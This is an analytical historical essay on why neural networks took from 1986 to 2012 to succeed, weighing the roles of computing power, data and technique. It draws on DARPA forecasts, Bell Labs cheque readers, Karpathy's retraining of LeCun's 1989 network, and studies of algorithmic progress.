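Because training time grows with the cube of a network's size, faster hardware is much less useful than its speed suggests. Alspector and a colleague had shown that dedicated circuits could speed up one learning procedure by a factor of about a million. Hinton welcomed this but warned that it was "not a panacea." Under the cube rule, a machine a million times faster can train a network only 100 times larger in the same time. The speed-up of 100,000 in the DARPA forecast would allow a network about 46 times larger. The text-to-speech network had 18,629 connections, so the larger version would have about 860,000. By this reckoning, even if the forecast had been fully met by 1994, the resulting network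 would still have been far smaller than a brain.

A reader in 1989 could have combined the rule with the study's figures to estimate when a network the size of the human brain could be trained. Sejnowski told audiences that the text-to-speech network had learned overnight. The panels estimated that the human brain has $10^{14}$ connections, over five billion times as many as that network. Training a network of that size overnight would require a machine about $10^{29}$ times faster, which is 97 doublings away. At 18 months per doubling, such a machine would arrive in 2133. Allowing thirty years for the training instead of one night brings the date forward only to about 2113.

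That forecast would have greatly overestimated the computation needed for training. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If the text-to-speech network's night of training lasted 12 hours on a machine as fast as the VAX, the cube rule implies that GPT-3 needed tens of millions of times more computation than OpenAI used. The error comes mostly from the third $N$, for the number of sweeps through the training data. Developers train language models on so much text that the network goes through most of it only about once, so the number of sweeps hardly grows with size. With $N^2$ in place of $N^3$, the estimate is within a factor of ten of the real figure. Some of that closeness is luck, since a single small network is weak evidence for an extrapolation across seven orders of magnitude.

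The shortage of computing power was therefore only partly foreseeable. A careful reader could have seen that the machines of 1988 were far too slow, but Hinton's rule gives far too high a training requirement when extrapolated to the networks of 2020. Such a reader would have been right to expect little from the 1990s but badly wrong about when networks of that size would become practical.

### The press and the companies

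Journalists and salespeople were less restrained than Widrow and Hinton. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reprints a February 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich, who had watched Sejnowski play a tape of his network's garbled early speech to a jubilant lecture audience. She reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. She wrote that the military could expect self-navigating tanks and missiles that chased their targets, and that businesses could expect face recognition and computer loan officers and bond traders.

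Estimates of the number of neural-network companies varied. *Feb. 15, 1988*, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's look back at a *Computerworld* issue that discussed the technology's "glamour and glitches", mentions hundreds of new firms. *low iq computing*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in September 1989, lists airlines that were starting to allocate seats with neural networks and banks that reported fewer defaults. Readers could try the technology at home with a $99 program.

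Some of this was true, and much of the rest came true later, as neural networks went on to read cheques and recognise faces. Few of the claims can count as failed forecasts, because hardly any included a year. But they did not clearly separate demonstrations from products. Freundlich's list of job-specific networks that companies had developed includes a signature checker, a heart monitor and a system that recognised 11 kinds of aircraft, and it doesn't distinguish those in daily use from the others. The DARPA panels had made that distinction for 77 projects a year earlier and found only four in daily use.

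One claim did include a rough date. In an unsigned article, Tech Monitor wrote of "the certainty that in a decade or two" a robot with a neural network would drive a truck or train more safely than any human. If the article comes from the late 1980s, as its subject suggests, the prediction clearly failed, because no such truck was on the road by about 2009, when the deadline passed.

The DARPA forecast changed as it reached the public. Popular Science reported that within five years a network's electronic neurons could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, and that this would make it possible to detect stealth aircraft and monitor battlefields. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, and he added that bees can evade and can choose routes and targets. But the panels had forecast only the amount of hardware.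 A computer with as many connections as a bee can't necessarily do what a bee does, and the panels had not predicted when one could.

### No date for human-level AI

None of the central documents of the revival gives a year for human-level AI. The overview of the DARPA study places the human brain far beyond the edge of its charts. Hinton ended his 1989 survey with the hope that attempts at hard tasks such as speech recognition "may actually succeed." Some leading connectionist may have named a year in an interview or in conversation, but no such date became part of the field's published case.

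The closest thing to a collective estimate is in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain*, from November 1988. Researchers admitted that they were far from a machine that could think, and their guesses for when one would arrive ranged from 20 to 50 years, "or even never." The 20-year guess, which pointed to 2008, was wrong, while the 50-year guess still has 12 years to go, until 2038. The most precise date from the period is Moravec's 2028, which did not depend on backpropagation.

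The correction worked out earlier, that the wait for neural networks was 4.4 times as long as hoped, is therefore poorly supported. It used 1993 or 1994 as the date an enthusiast might have had in mind, the date by which the DARPA panels expected fast hardware. Desktop computers reached the expected speed about 15 years late. The connectionists never set a date for human-level AI, so nobody can measure how far off they were.

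## Whether neural networks stalled between 1986 and 2012

The end of the 26-year wait is as open to dispute as its beginning. Banks used neural networks to detect card fraud and read cheques for much of the 1990s and 2000s. In the usual story, though, neural networks had a few good years after 1986 and then made no progress until Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, writes that the research community "silently disappeared" for the 20 years from 1990, and wonders why. Most machine-learning researchers did lose interest in the method, but for closer to ten years than twenty.

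### Cheques, cards and backgammon

When LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988, he brought the code for a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. This lets it recognise a pen stroke anywhere in the image, with far fewer weights to learn than an ordinary network. Larry Jackel, who ran the research group, gave him a powerful computer and about 7,000 handwritten digits from US postcodes, a huge collection for the time. LeCun recalled in 2026 on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that within two months the network had beaten everyone else's results on those digits.

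Reading the amount on a cheque is harder, because the digits may touch and the machine has to work out where each one ends. LeCun and his colleagues built a system that tries many ways of cutting the writing into characters and picks the most plausible sequence. They trained the whole system together, supplying the correct sequence of characters but not their positions. By the late 1990s it was reading 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019). The network LeCun described in a 1998 paper had only 60,000 weights, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

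The group also spent a decade designing neural-network chips. One ran a digit-reading network in about a millisecond, some 500 times faster than the best workstations. But the commercial readers ran software on standard signal-processing chips instead.

Other companies made money from neural networks. HNC, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen of the DARPA study had co-founded, launched a card-fraud detector in 1992. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton cites fraud detection as a practical use of backpropagation that was common even while machine-learning researchers were abandoning the method. At IBM in the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After about 1.5 million training games, it lost a 40-game match to a former world champion by one point.

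Neural networks had less success in speech recognition. The established systems used hidden Markov models, which combine the likelihood of each sound with the odds that one sound or word follows another. Bottou's *Neural Networks as Statistical Learning Systems* describes hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models in which both parts were trained together. But according to Communications of the ACM, the dictation programs sold by the end of the 1990s came out of statistical work that IBM had begun in the 1970s without neural networks.

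Long short-term memory also had a slow start. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested it in 1997 on artificial puzzles, some of which required the network to remember an item for a thousand steps. A network of this kind did not win contests in reading joined-up handwriting until 2009.

The neural networks that succeeded in the 1990s were small and did narrow tasks for which training data was easy to get. The US Postal Service had plenty of handwritten digits, cardholders report fraudulent charges, and a backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs. Attempts to go further mostly failed. Networks did poorly on larger and more complex images, and Hinton says that networks with several hidden layers, other than convolutional ones, did little that was impressive outside toy examples. So the method did stall in one important sense, because researchers could not extend it to the harder problems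 that had excited people in 1986.

In a 1994 *Wired* interview (kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions), Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design who also worked on neural hardware, said that neural networks were not going to take over the world in five years. He advised choosing tasks where they had a slight edge over the entrenched technology. His forecast was right, and it is one of the few by enthusiasts in those years that gave a time frame.

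### The move to support vector machines

Support vector machines, the method that displaced neural networks, came from Jackel's own group. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates their invention to 1991, when a colleague decided to implement an algorithm by the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. A support vector machine classifies a new example by comparing it with selected training examples and adding up the weighted similarities. Training sets the weights to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find.

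Support vector machines took less expertise to use than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. By 1998 physicists were analysing them as a general alternative to neural networks, as Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky did in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*. Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find the best weights. In an interview with Vassilis Galanos (2024), Hinton complains that people assumed for many years, without ever checking, that networks would get stuck in local minima.

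The switch was sensible for many problems. Hinton distinguishes between two kinds of data. The kind statisticians usually study has perhaps a hundred measurements per example, a lot of noise and a fairly simple pattern, while images and speech have very elaborate patterns. Support vector machines suit the first kind. Images and speech require building complicated features from simpler ones, which support vector machines can't do because they have only one layer of adjustable weights, like the networks Minsky and Papert analysed in 1969.

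LeCun thinks researchers made a clear methodological mistake. He says neural networks performed well, but people dropped them because other methods were easier to analyse. Liu reproduces a conversation that supports him, in which one speaker recalls the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller saying, in about 2003, that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to be worth pursuing.

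The other speaker, Peter Norvig of Google, remembers a better reason for distrust. Researchers working on the digits would discuss what to change to deal with "sample number 347." A high score on a small collection means little if people have tuned the system to individual examples in it. This objection became much weaker once the Bell Labs system was reading a tenth of the country's cheques, because nobody had tuned it to those cheques individually.

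Part of the decline at Bell Labs came from AT&T's breakup in 1996 rather than from the method. LeCun's researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their work into products went to Lucent, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, by LeCun's account, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun stopped working on neural networks that year, turned to image compression, and didn't return to them until 2002. He celebrated when the patents expired in 2007.

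Most first-hand accounts of how far neural networks fell out of favor come from people who stood by them and turned out to be right. They may remember the hostility as worse than it was. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* quotes LeCun as saying that others saw him and his friends as "marginal crazy people." But outsiders had a similar impression. The Understanding AI article is by someone who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 and gathered from the lectures and the textbook that neural networks had become a backwater.

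However, the decline started later than Liu's dates suggest. AI textbooks of the 1980s left out neural networks, but the standard textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters, and students in the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. DARPA's programme also ran into the mid-1990s. LeCun says the "winter" began around then and lasted over a decade.

### The Canadian programme

Around 2003 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme of projects, workshops and summer schools. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio (who had worked with LeCun on the cheque reader) used it to revive interest in neural networks, which LeCun says took about ten years.

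Their first big result was the deep belief network of 2006. Its layers were trained one at a time on unlabelled data, each learning the common patterns in the output of the layer below, so backpropagation then only had to fine-tune weights that were already useful.

In 2007 the group proposed a workshop to the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, and the organisers rejected it. The group held it anyway with Canadian money, and hundreds of people came. By then the group was calling the subject deep learning, partly because "neural network" had become a joke. LeCun says conferences had been rejecting most papers on neural networks because few reviewers were interested in them, and that the new community helped by supplying reviewers who worked on the subject.

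Training the layers one at a time turned out to be unnecessary. Backpropagation could train a deep network from scratch if its designers used a better squashing function and kept the signals in each layer on a suitable scale. LeCun calls this a surprise. Still, the discovery that layers could be trained one at a time had persuaded researchers to try deep networks again.

Neural networks advanced first in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used them to identify sounds slightly better than the established technology did, Hinton told Galanos. By 2012 Google was using neural networks for speech recognition on Android phones.

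Computer vision researchers resisted neural networks for longer. LeCun's 2011 submission to the field's main conference described a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. The network equalled or beat the best existing systems and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anyone would have a network learn features that a programmer could build in. This account of the rejection is LeCun's own, but a machine-learning conference did accept the paper.

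When a field ignores a method, it is hard to judge the method by its results. Nobody entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010 or 2011, so the wins by support vector machines in those years did not show that they were better than deep networks.

### The bets of 1995

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two written bets about neural networks, which Hinton showed his students in his 2012 lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with definite conditions and bounds, of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with the condition that he would still win if he found the explanation himself. In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

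Each man lost the bet he had proposed. No such theory existed in 2000, and Vapnik was still criticising deep learning as ad hoc in 2015, according to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015). People were still using neural networks in 2005, when the Canadian programme was about two years old.

Few forecasters could have been better placed. One ran the group with the most successful neural networks in the world, and the other worked down the hall on the leading rival method. Vapnik was unlucky in his wording, since a single user made "nobody" false. He would have won if he had predicted that most machine-learning researchers would give up on neural networks by 2005. But anyone who took that correct forecast as a guide to the method's future would have been badly wrong by 2012.

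Jackel was wrong about what limited neural networks. Both men were arguing over theory, but Hinton concluded that the limits were practical, because the computers and datasets were too small. Deep learning succeeded in 2012 without the theoretical understanding that Jackel had expected by 2000. A forecaster who treated a good theory as a prerequisite would have predicted too late a date for that success.

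### Late or wrong

The enthusiasts of the 1980s assumed that a correct method would soon succeed. Many people in the following decades made the opposite error of taking a method's lack of success so far as proof that it was wrong. *Magna Alta Doctrina*, an essay on deep learning, opens with a 2017 remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin about what everybody knew about AI when he studied computer science in the 1990s: "People tried it, they tried neural nets and none of it worked." By 2017, Google had paid $44 million for the start-up that Hinton formed with the two students who won the 2012 contest.

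Hinton's missed deadlines had given sceptics reason to doubt him. As a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, he kept promising his supervisor that he would switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't get his networks to work within six months, and each time he needed another six. In 2024 he said it was lucky he hadn't told his supervisor it would take 50 years.

In a well-known 2007 dismissal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Cotra's forecasts, mocked people outside the field who kept proposing neural networks as a revolutionary new idea. "This cached thought has been around for three decades," he wrote. "Still no general intelligence."

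Participants in a later online discussion disagreed about how much to hold this against Yudkowsky. One said he had simply been wrong, and collected other passages in which he seemed to expect little from neural networks. A defender answered that the post was mainly about unoriginal thinking and that neural networks needed several more advances after 2007 to do what they do now, but conceded that the post counted against Yudkowsky's sense of which research would work. A third participant thought that the naive view that networks would show human-like abilities once they reached human-like sizes had held up well.

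Yudkowsky also argued, correctly, that a network's resemblance to the brain in one respect, such as having many simple connected parts, is no reason to expect it to be intelligent. This would have been true even if neural networks had succeeded in 1990. His appeal to the three decades is weaker, because he himself wrote in 2008 that neural networks were among the techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades," though he objected that nobody could see how they reached their decisions.

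How much a long wait should count against a method depends on how soon one had reason to expect success. Let $p$ be the probability one first gave to the method being right, and $s$ the chance that a right method would have succeeded by now. If a wrong method never succeeds, the probability that the method is right after a wait without success is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose someone in 1986 gave neural networks a 50% chance of leading to general intelligence. If they were 90% sure that the right method would produce it by 2007, its absence that year should have cut the 50% to 9%. If they had given the right method only a 10% chance of succeeding by then, the 50% should have fallen only to 47%. The DARPA study's figures supported the second estimate. If the speed of affordable computers doubled every 18 months, it would not match the brain's until 2033, so the absence of general intelligence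 in 2007 was almost no evidence against neural networks.

The promoter of any failed method can say that it needs more time. That excuse is more credible if it rests on a calculation that somebody could have made beforehand, and if the method improves as the missing resource arrives. Neural networks meet both conditions, since they progressed from recognising single digits in 1989 to reading cheques in 1996 and recognising speech in 2009 as computers grew faster. But hidden Markov models and support vector machines were improving over the same years. Until about 2009, a fair-minded observer had good reason to consider neural networks promising but little reason to rank them first.

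### Which success ends the wait

Neural networks set a record on handwritten digits three years after the 1986 *Nature* paper. They reached commercial cheque readers after ten years, and succeeded in speech recognition after 23 and in computer vision after 26.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the delay from the past success that most resembles the thing being forecast. For an AI product that does one well-defined job with plenty of training data, the nearest precedent is the cheque reader, which took about ten years. The 26 years from 1986 to 2012 measure how long it took sceptical researchers to change their minds, which depended on reviewers and funding as well as on what the networks could do. For human-level AI, the 1980s revival provides no completed wait to use as a precedent, because that wait is still going on after 40 years.

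## Whether computing power, data or technique was missing

In his 2012 lecture, Hinton told his students he thought backpropagation had really been held back because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started their deep networks with badly chosen weights. These weights were usually too small, so the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* reprints a later version of the list, in which Hinton changed the factors to millions for computing speed and thousands for data, and added that researchers had used the wrong squashing function.

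Whether a computer is too slow depends on the task, and Hinton didn't specify one. The old machines look further behind each time neural networks succeed at something harder, which may be why his figures grew. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton calls the increase in computing power "the deciding factor" and gives much of the credit for deep learning to the people who built fast computers and large datasets.

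Norvig ranks the causes the same way in an interview that Liu quotes. In about 1981, after Hinton gave a talk at Berkeley, Norvig and some fellow graduate students wrote a neural network from scratch. It learned to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, and then learned a slightly harder task. They ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, but it never settled on a solution, so they went back to programs built from explicit knowledge. Norvig guesses that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds.

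He may be right, but a network can also fail to settle because its starting weights are bad or its program has a bug. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams tried backpropagation in 1981, got poor results and dropped it. When Hinton went back to it in 1985, it worked quite well. Memories like these can't show whether slow computers or poor technique caused the failures. Finding out takes experiments that change one and keep the other fixed.

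### How the error signal dies out

Both of the technical faults on Hinton's list weaken the error signal, which shrinks or grows at every layer with the size of the weight and the slope of the squashing function. With the logistic function's maximum slope of 0.25, weights around 1 and a single unit in each layer, ten layers multiply the signal by at most

$$0.25^{10} \approx 0.00000095$$

or about one millionth. The weights nearest the input then receive corrections a million times smaller than those nearest the output, and hardly change.

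Larger weights don't reliably solve the problem. A weight of 4 would exactly offset a slope of 0.25, but it tends to push the next unit's total input away from zero, to where the curve is flatter. At a total input of 4, the slope is only 0.018. Even if the units stayed at the steepest point, weights of 8 would double the signal at each layer, making it 1,024 times larger after ten layers.

Real layers have many units, whose signals add up and partly cancel. Suppose the starting weights are random, with an average of zero and a typical size of $\sigma$, and the layer above has $n$ units. Passing back through one layer then multiplies the typical signal by about

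$$\sigma \sqrt{n} \times \text{slope}$$

Choosing $\sigma$ to make this equal to 1 keeps the signal from fading or exploding. With the logistic function and 1,000 units per layer, the typical weight must be about 0.13. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that matching the starting weights to the layer in this way made deep networks much easier to train.

The other remedy is the rectified unit, which puts out zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged:

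$$y = \max(0, x)$$

The rectified linear function has a slope of exactly 1 whenever a unit is active, so an active unit doesn't shrink the signal. Between 2009 and 2011, groups around LeCun, Hinton and Bengio each found that this function usually worked better than smooth activation functions. According to Skynet Today, the result surprised them because the function has a corner at zero, where its slope is undefined.

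Neither remedy needs a faster computer. By 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs were already using part of the first one, setting the range of each unit's starting weights by its number of inputs. So one laboratory could use a technique that most of the field lacked.

### The 1989 network, retrained in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading postcode digits to measure what modern technique could have done for that laboratory. The original network, which had only 9,760 weights, trained for three days on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through 7,291 images. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster, without using the laptop's graphics processor.

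He then changed the technique and the amount of data separately. The table gives the share of test digits that the network misread:

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Technique of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Technique of 2022 | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a larger standard collection, to the same size. His 4.09% error rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 5.00% that LeCun's group reported in 1989. The four results in the table are comparable with one another, but the test set had only 2,007 digits, so the gap between 1.59% and 1.25% is about seven digits. Karpathy also watched the test results as he chose his changes, which probably makes modern technique look slightly better than it is.

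The error rate fell by 2.84 percentage points in total, but the share credited to technique depends on whether technique or extra data is counted first. If technique is counted first, it accounts for 2.50 points, or 88%. If the extra data is counted first, technique accounts for only 52%. There is no single right way to divide the credit, because the effects partly overlap. Modern technique and extra data both help stop the network from memorising its training images.

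The biggest single gain from technique also depended on data and computing power. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel in random directions cut the error rate from 3.59% to 2.19%, but it works by creating more data, and the network needs more sweeps to benefit. With all of Karpathy's modern changes, the Sun workstation would have needed nearly 12 days instead of three. His run with 50,000 images and 1989 technique made 100 sweeps, about 30 times as many presentations as the original, and would have taken three months on the workstation. Bell Labs could have spent 12 days on one experiment, but three months would have been much harder to justify.

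After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a tiny version of the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, and it did worse than the 1989 design. Other modern additions mostly help keep much larger networks stable. He concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989 with everything he knew, he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

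In 2010 many researchers still thought that training a deep non-convolutional network by backpropagation alone was hopeless because the error signals faded. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), from Schmidhuber's laboratory, asked whether such networks failed or just needed more training. They trained five non-convolutional networks, with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12.11 million weights, without first training the layers one at a time.

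The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. A more complex method had set the previous record of 0.39%. Many of the misclassified digits were ambiguous, and the network's second choice was correct for 30 of the 35. Training took 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, the same training would have taken about half a year.

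The card made up to 5 billion weight updates per second, where one update is one correction to one weight. Over 114.5 hours that comes to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ updates. If each update took no longer than processing one interconnect, a machine with the $10^7$ interconnects per second typical of 1988 would have needed

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{15}}{10^7} = 2 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds}$$

or over six years. At the $10^{12}$ that the DARPA panels expected by 1994, it would have taken about half an hour.

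But an update takes about three times as much computation as an interconnect. The computer multiplies by the weight once to pass activity forwards and again to pass the error signal back, then does a third multiplication to work out the correction. This raises the two running times to nearly 20 years and about an hour and three-quarters. A laboratory that started the run in 1988 would have finished in about 2008, and would have done better to wait and buy a faster computer.

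Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment supports this, but it also used good technique, in a form so simple that it is easy to overlook. Their version of backpropagation differed slightly from that of 1986. They used a squashing function with a slope of up to 1.14 and random starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For their network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units, the formula for the error signal gives a factor of about 1.04 per layer, very close to the factor of 1 that would keep the signal the same size. With the logistic function and the same weights, the factor would have been at most 0.23, and the signal would have fallen below a hundred-thousandth of its size between the top hidden layer and the bottom one.

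Data mattered too. Before every sweep, a program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training images, so that the network rarely saw the same image twice. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained small networks with one hidden layer of 800 units. These misread about 1.8% of the test digits when trained without warped images and about 0.7% when trained with them. The deep network, with nearly 18 times as many weights, halved the lower rate. Warping the images for the small networks therefore reduced errors more than the extra size did, but warping them for the large network also took computing power. An ordinary processor needed a minute and a half to warp the images for one sweep, so the team had to move most of that work to the graphics card as well.

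### ImageNet and the 2012 network

Warping images of digits produces convincing new ones, but no program in 2010 could turn a few thousand photographs into a realistic sample of the world's objects, so people had to collect and label real photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to gather pictures for most of the nouns in WordNet, a large database of English words. Understanding AI reports that most of her colleagues thought the planned size was ludicrous. She paid people over the internet to label the pictures, and in 2009 her group released ImageNet, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

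The annual contest used 1,000 categories and allowed a program five guesses per image. The first winner, in 2010, was wrong nearly 30% of the time. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. By 2015 further work on such networks had reduced the error rate to about 5%.

The 2012 network drew on computing power, data and technique. Its convolutional design dated from the 1980s, but its rectified units were recent, and so was dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The network ran on graphics cards and learned from ImageNet, which Hinton describes as the first database of real images large enough to show what neural networks could do.

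Of the three, data is the hardest to imagine arriving much earlier. A rich laboratory could rent a supercomputer in 1993, and a clever student could have tried the rectified linear unit. But millions of varied photographs and a cheap way to label them depended on the web, which grew for reasons unrelated to neural networks. A forecaster tracking only computer speeds would have missed this prerequisite.

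### Whether technique had to wait for cheap computers

The evidence so far suggests that missing techniques caused a modest part of the delay. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, argues that even this part came from a shortage of computing power. He thinks researchers with the right techniques could have built impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of the day, years before they did. But finding those techniques would have taken many failed experiments on the same machines, and nobody would pay for that. Once a single run cost almost nothing, a few poorly funded people could run enough experiments to find the techniques that worked.

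Each run of Cireşan's experiment took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, so one card could complete about 380 runs in five years. An ordinary processor of the same date could complete nine or ten. A researcher who has only ten attempts will probably not use one on an idea that everyone thinks is hopeless.

Gwern adds that small computers favour the wrong methods. When data and computing power are scarce, a researcher who builds knowledge into a program by hand will usually beat one who leaves everything to learning. The learning method then attracts fewer researchers and falls further behind, and without larger machines nobody can see that it would win on them. Gwern concludes that no plausible change to history would have brought deep learning decades earlier. Inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, and some designs that became important after 2012 had appeared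 in the 1980s without any effect.

The argument works well for rectified units and dropout, which researchers adopted because they did well in tests, without prior proof that they would help. It works badly for the starting weights, because the fading signal can be calculated on paper by multiplying 0.25 by itself ten times. Hochreiter had analysed the problem mathematically in 1991, and Bell Labs was already adjusting its starting weights. Glorot and Bengio's remedy could have come in the early 1990s if more people had asked why deep networks failed. Skynet Today similarly criticises researchers for being slow to ask why the old approach hadn't worked.

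The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute. Almost every technique in the field came out of an experiment, and every experiment used a computer, so one could credit almost any technique to hardware. The number of attempts also depends on how many people are making them. After most machine-learning researchers left neural networks in the 1990s, the few who remained would have made fewer attempts even with the same machines.

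With today's knowledge, older computers could have done quite a lot on some tasks. Training TD-Gammon took roughly $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations. A machine running at a million operations per second, about the speed of many AI laboratories' computers since the 1960s, could have done that in about eight months. Cireşan's digit reader needed about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, counting six for each weight update. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1993 could have performed them in about 28 hours.

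That second figure is the best case. Cireşan's networks updated their weights after every image, and Cireşan and colleagues note that this work is difficult to split among many processors because they spend so long exchanging results. But even at a tenth of full speed, the run would have taken less than two weeks. So a very rich laboratory could probably have built the best digit reader of 2010 in 1993, if its researchers had known exactly what to do. They would also have had to justify using the world's fastest computer for a slight improvement in reading digits.

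The inventor Danny Hillis came close to testing this. In the 1980s his company, Thinking Machines, built the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, partly with neural networks in mind. He told Web of Stories in 2016 that people ran neural networks on it, but that it was thousands of times too slow to make them really work. He put his error at a factor of a thousand, "maybe a million." His customers used the machine to look for oil and design aircraft instead. Hillis's figures have the same problem as Hinton's, because he doesn't say what the networks were meant to do. His account is still evidence that researchers with an exceptionally powerful machine in the 1980s did not achieve deep learning with it.

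Even with seven more years of progress in technique, the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition could not have come in the early 1990s. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, whose 2020 study was Cotra's main source on algorithms, found that by 2019 researchers could match the 2012 network with 44 times less computation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a factor of 44 is worth about eight years of hardware progress. Someone with the techniques of 2019 could therefore have matched the 2012 result on the hardware of about 2004, if ImageNet had existed. In practice it would have been harder, because until 2007 the only way to train a network on a graphics card was to write the calculation as graphics operations.

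### How far better algorithms depend on scale

Since 2024 researchers have tried to measure the contribution of technique to language models in the same way, by asking how much less computation a newer method needs to do equally well. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 22,000. They still concluded that growth in computing power had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

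The factor of 22,000 may overstate the importance of technique, because it assumes that an improvement saves the same share of computation at every scale, from a laptop to a data centre. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to do as well as before. Most of the newer components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The changes they tested together cut it by a factor of about eight, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 22.

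They then trained transformers and older long short-term memory networks at a range of sizes. Let $f(C)$ be the gain from the newer design, which means that it needs only $C/f(C)$ operations to match what the older design does with $C$. If the error of each design falls as a power of the computation, with exponent $\alpha$ for the old one and $\beta$ for the new, then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

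and the gain grows with scale whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was. Extrapolating to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the scale that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, they put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth more at larger scales. One was the transformer, and the other was a better way of dividing computation between more weights and more text.

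Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives two data points from an earlier version of these results. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. At that rate, ten times as much computation makes the gain about 2.6 times larger. If the same trend holds at smaller scales, the gain disappears at around $10^{13}$ operations, which would have taken a typical neural-network computer of 1988 about a week. Two points are weak evidence for this extrapolation, but it is consistent with Karpathy's failure to get any benefit from a transformer on the 1989 digits. If somebody had thought of the transformer in 1988, they might have seen no reason to keep it after a week-long test.

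This is better support for Gwern's argument than anything in the history of the 1990s. Fast computers let researchers try more ideas, and without them the benefit of some ideas is too small to notice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea could even make small networks worse and large ones better.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) examined well-known techniques case by case and also found that those with the greatest impact tended to depend on large amounts of computation. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that this pattern arose because developers were building larger and larger models and so looked for techniques that would work on them. If computing power had stayed scarce, researchers might have found more ways to get good results from small models, and nobody knows how well those might have worked.

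The extrapolation is the weakest part of the case Gundlach and colleagues make. Their largest networks had fewer than 30 million weights, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from such runs to 100,000 times as much computation. They ran no experiments on better training text, and they admit that more careful tuning of the older networks might narrow the gap.

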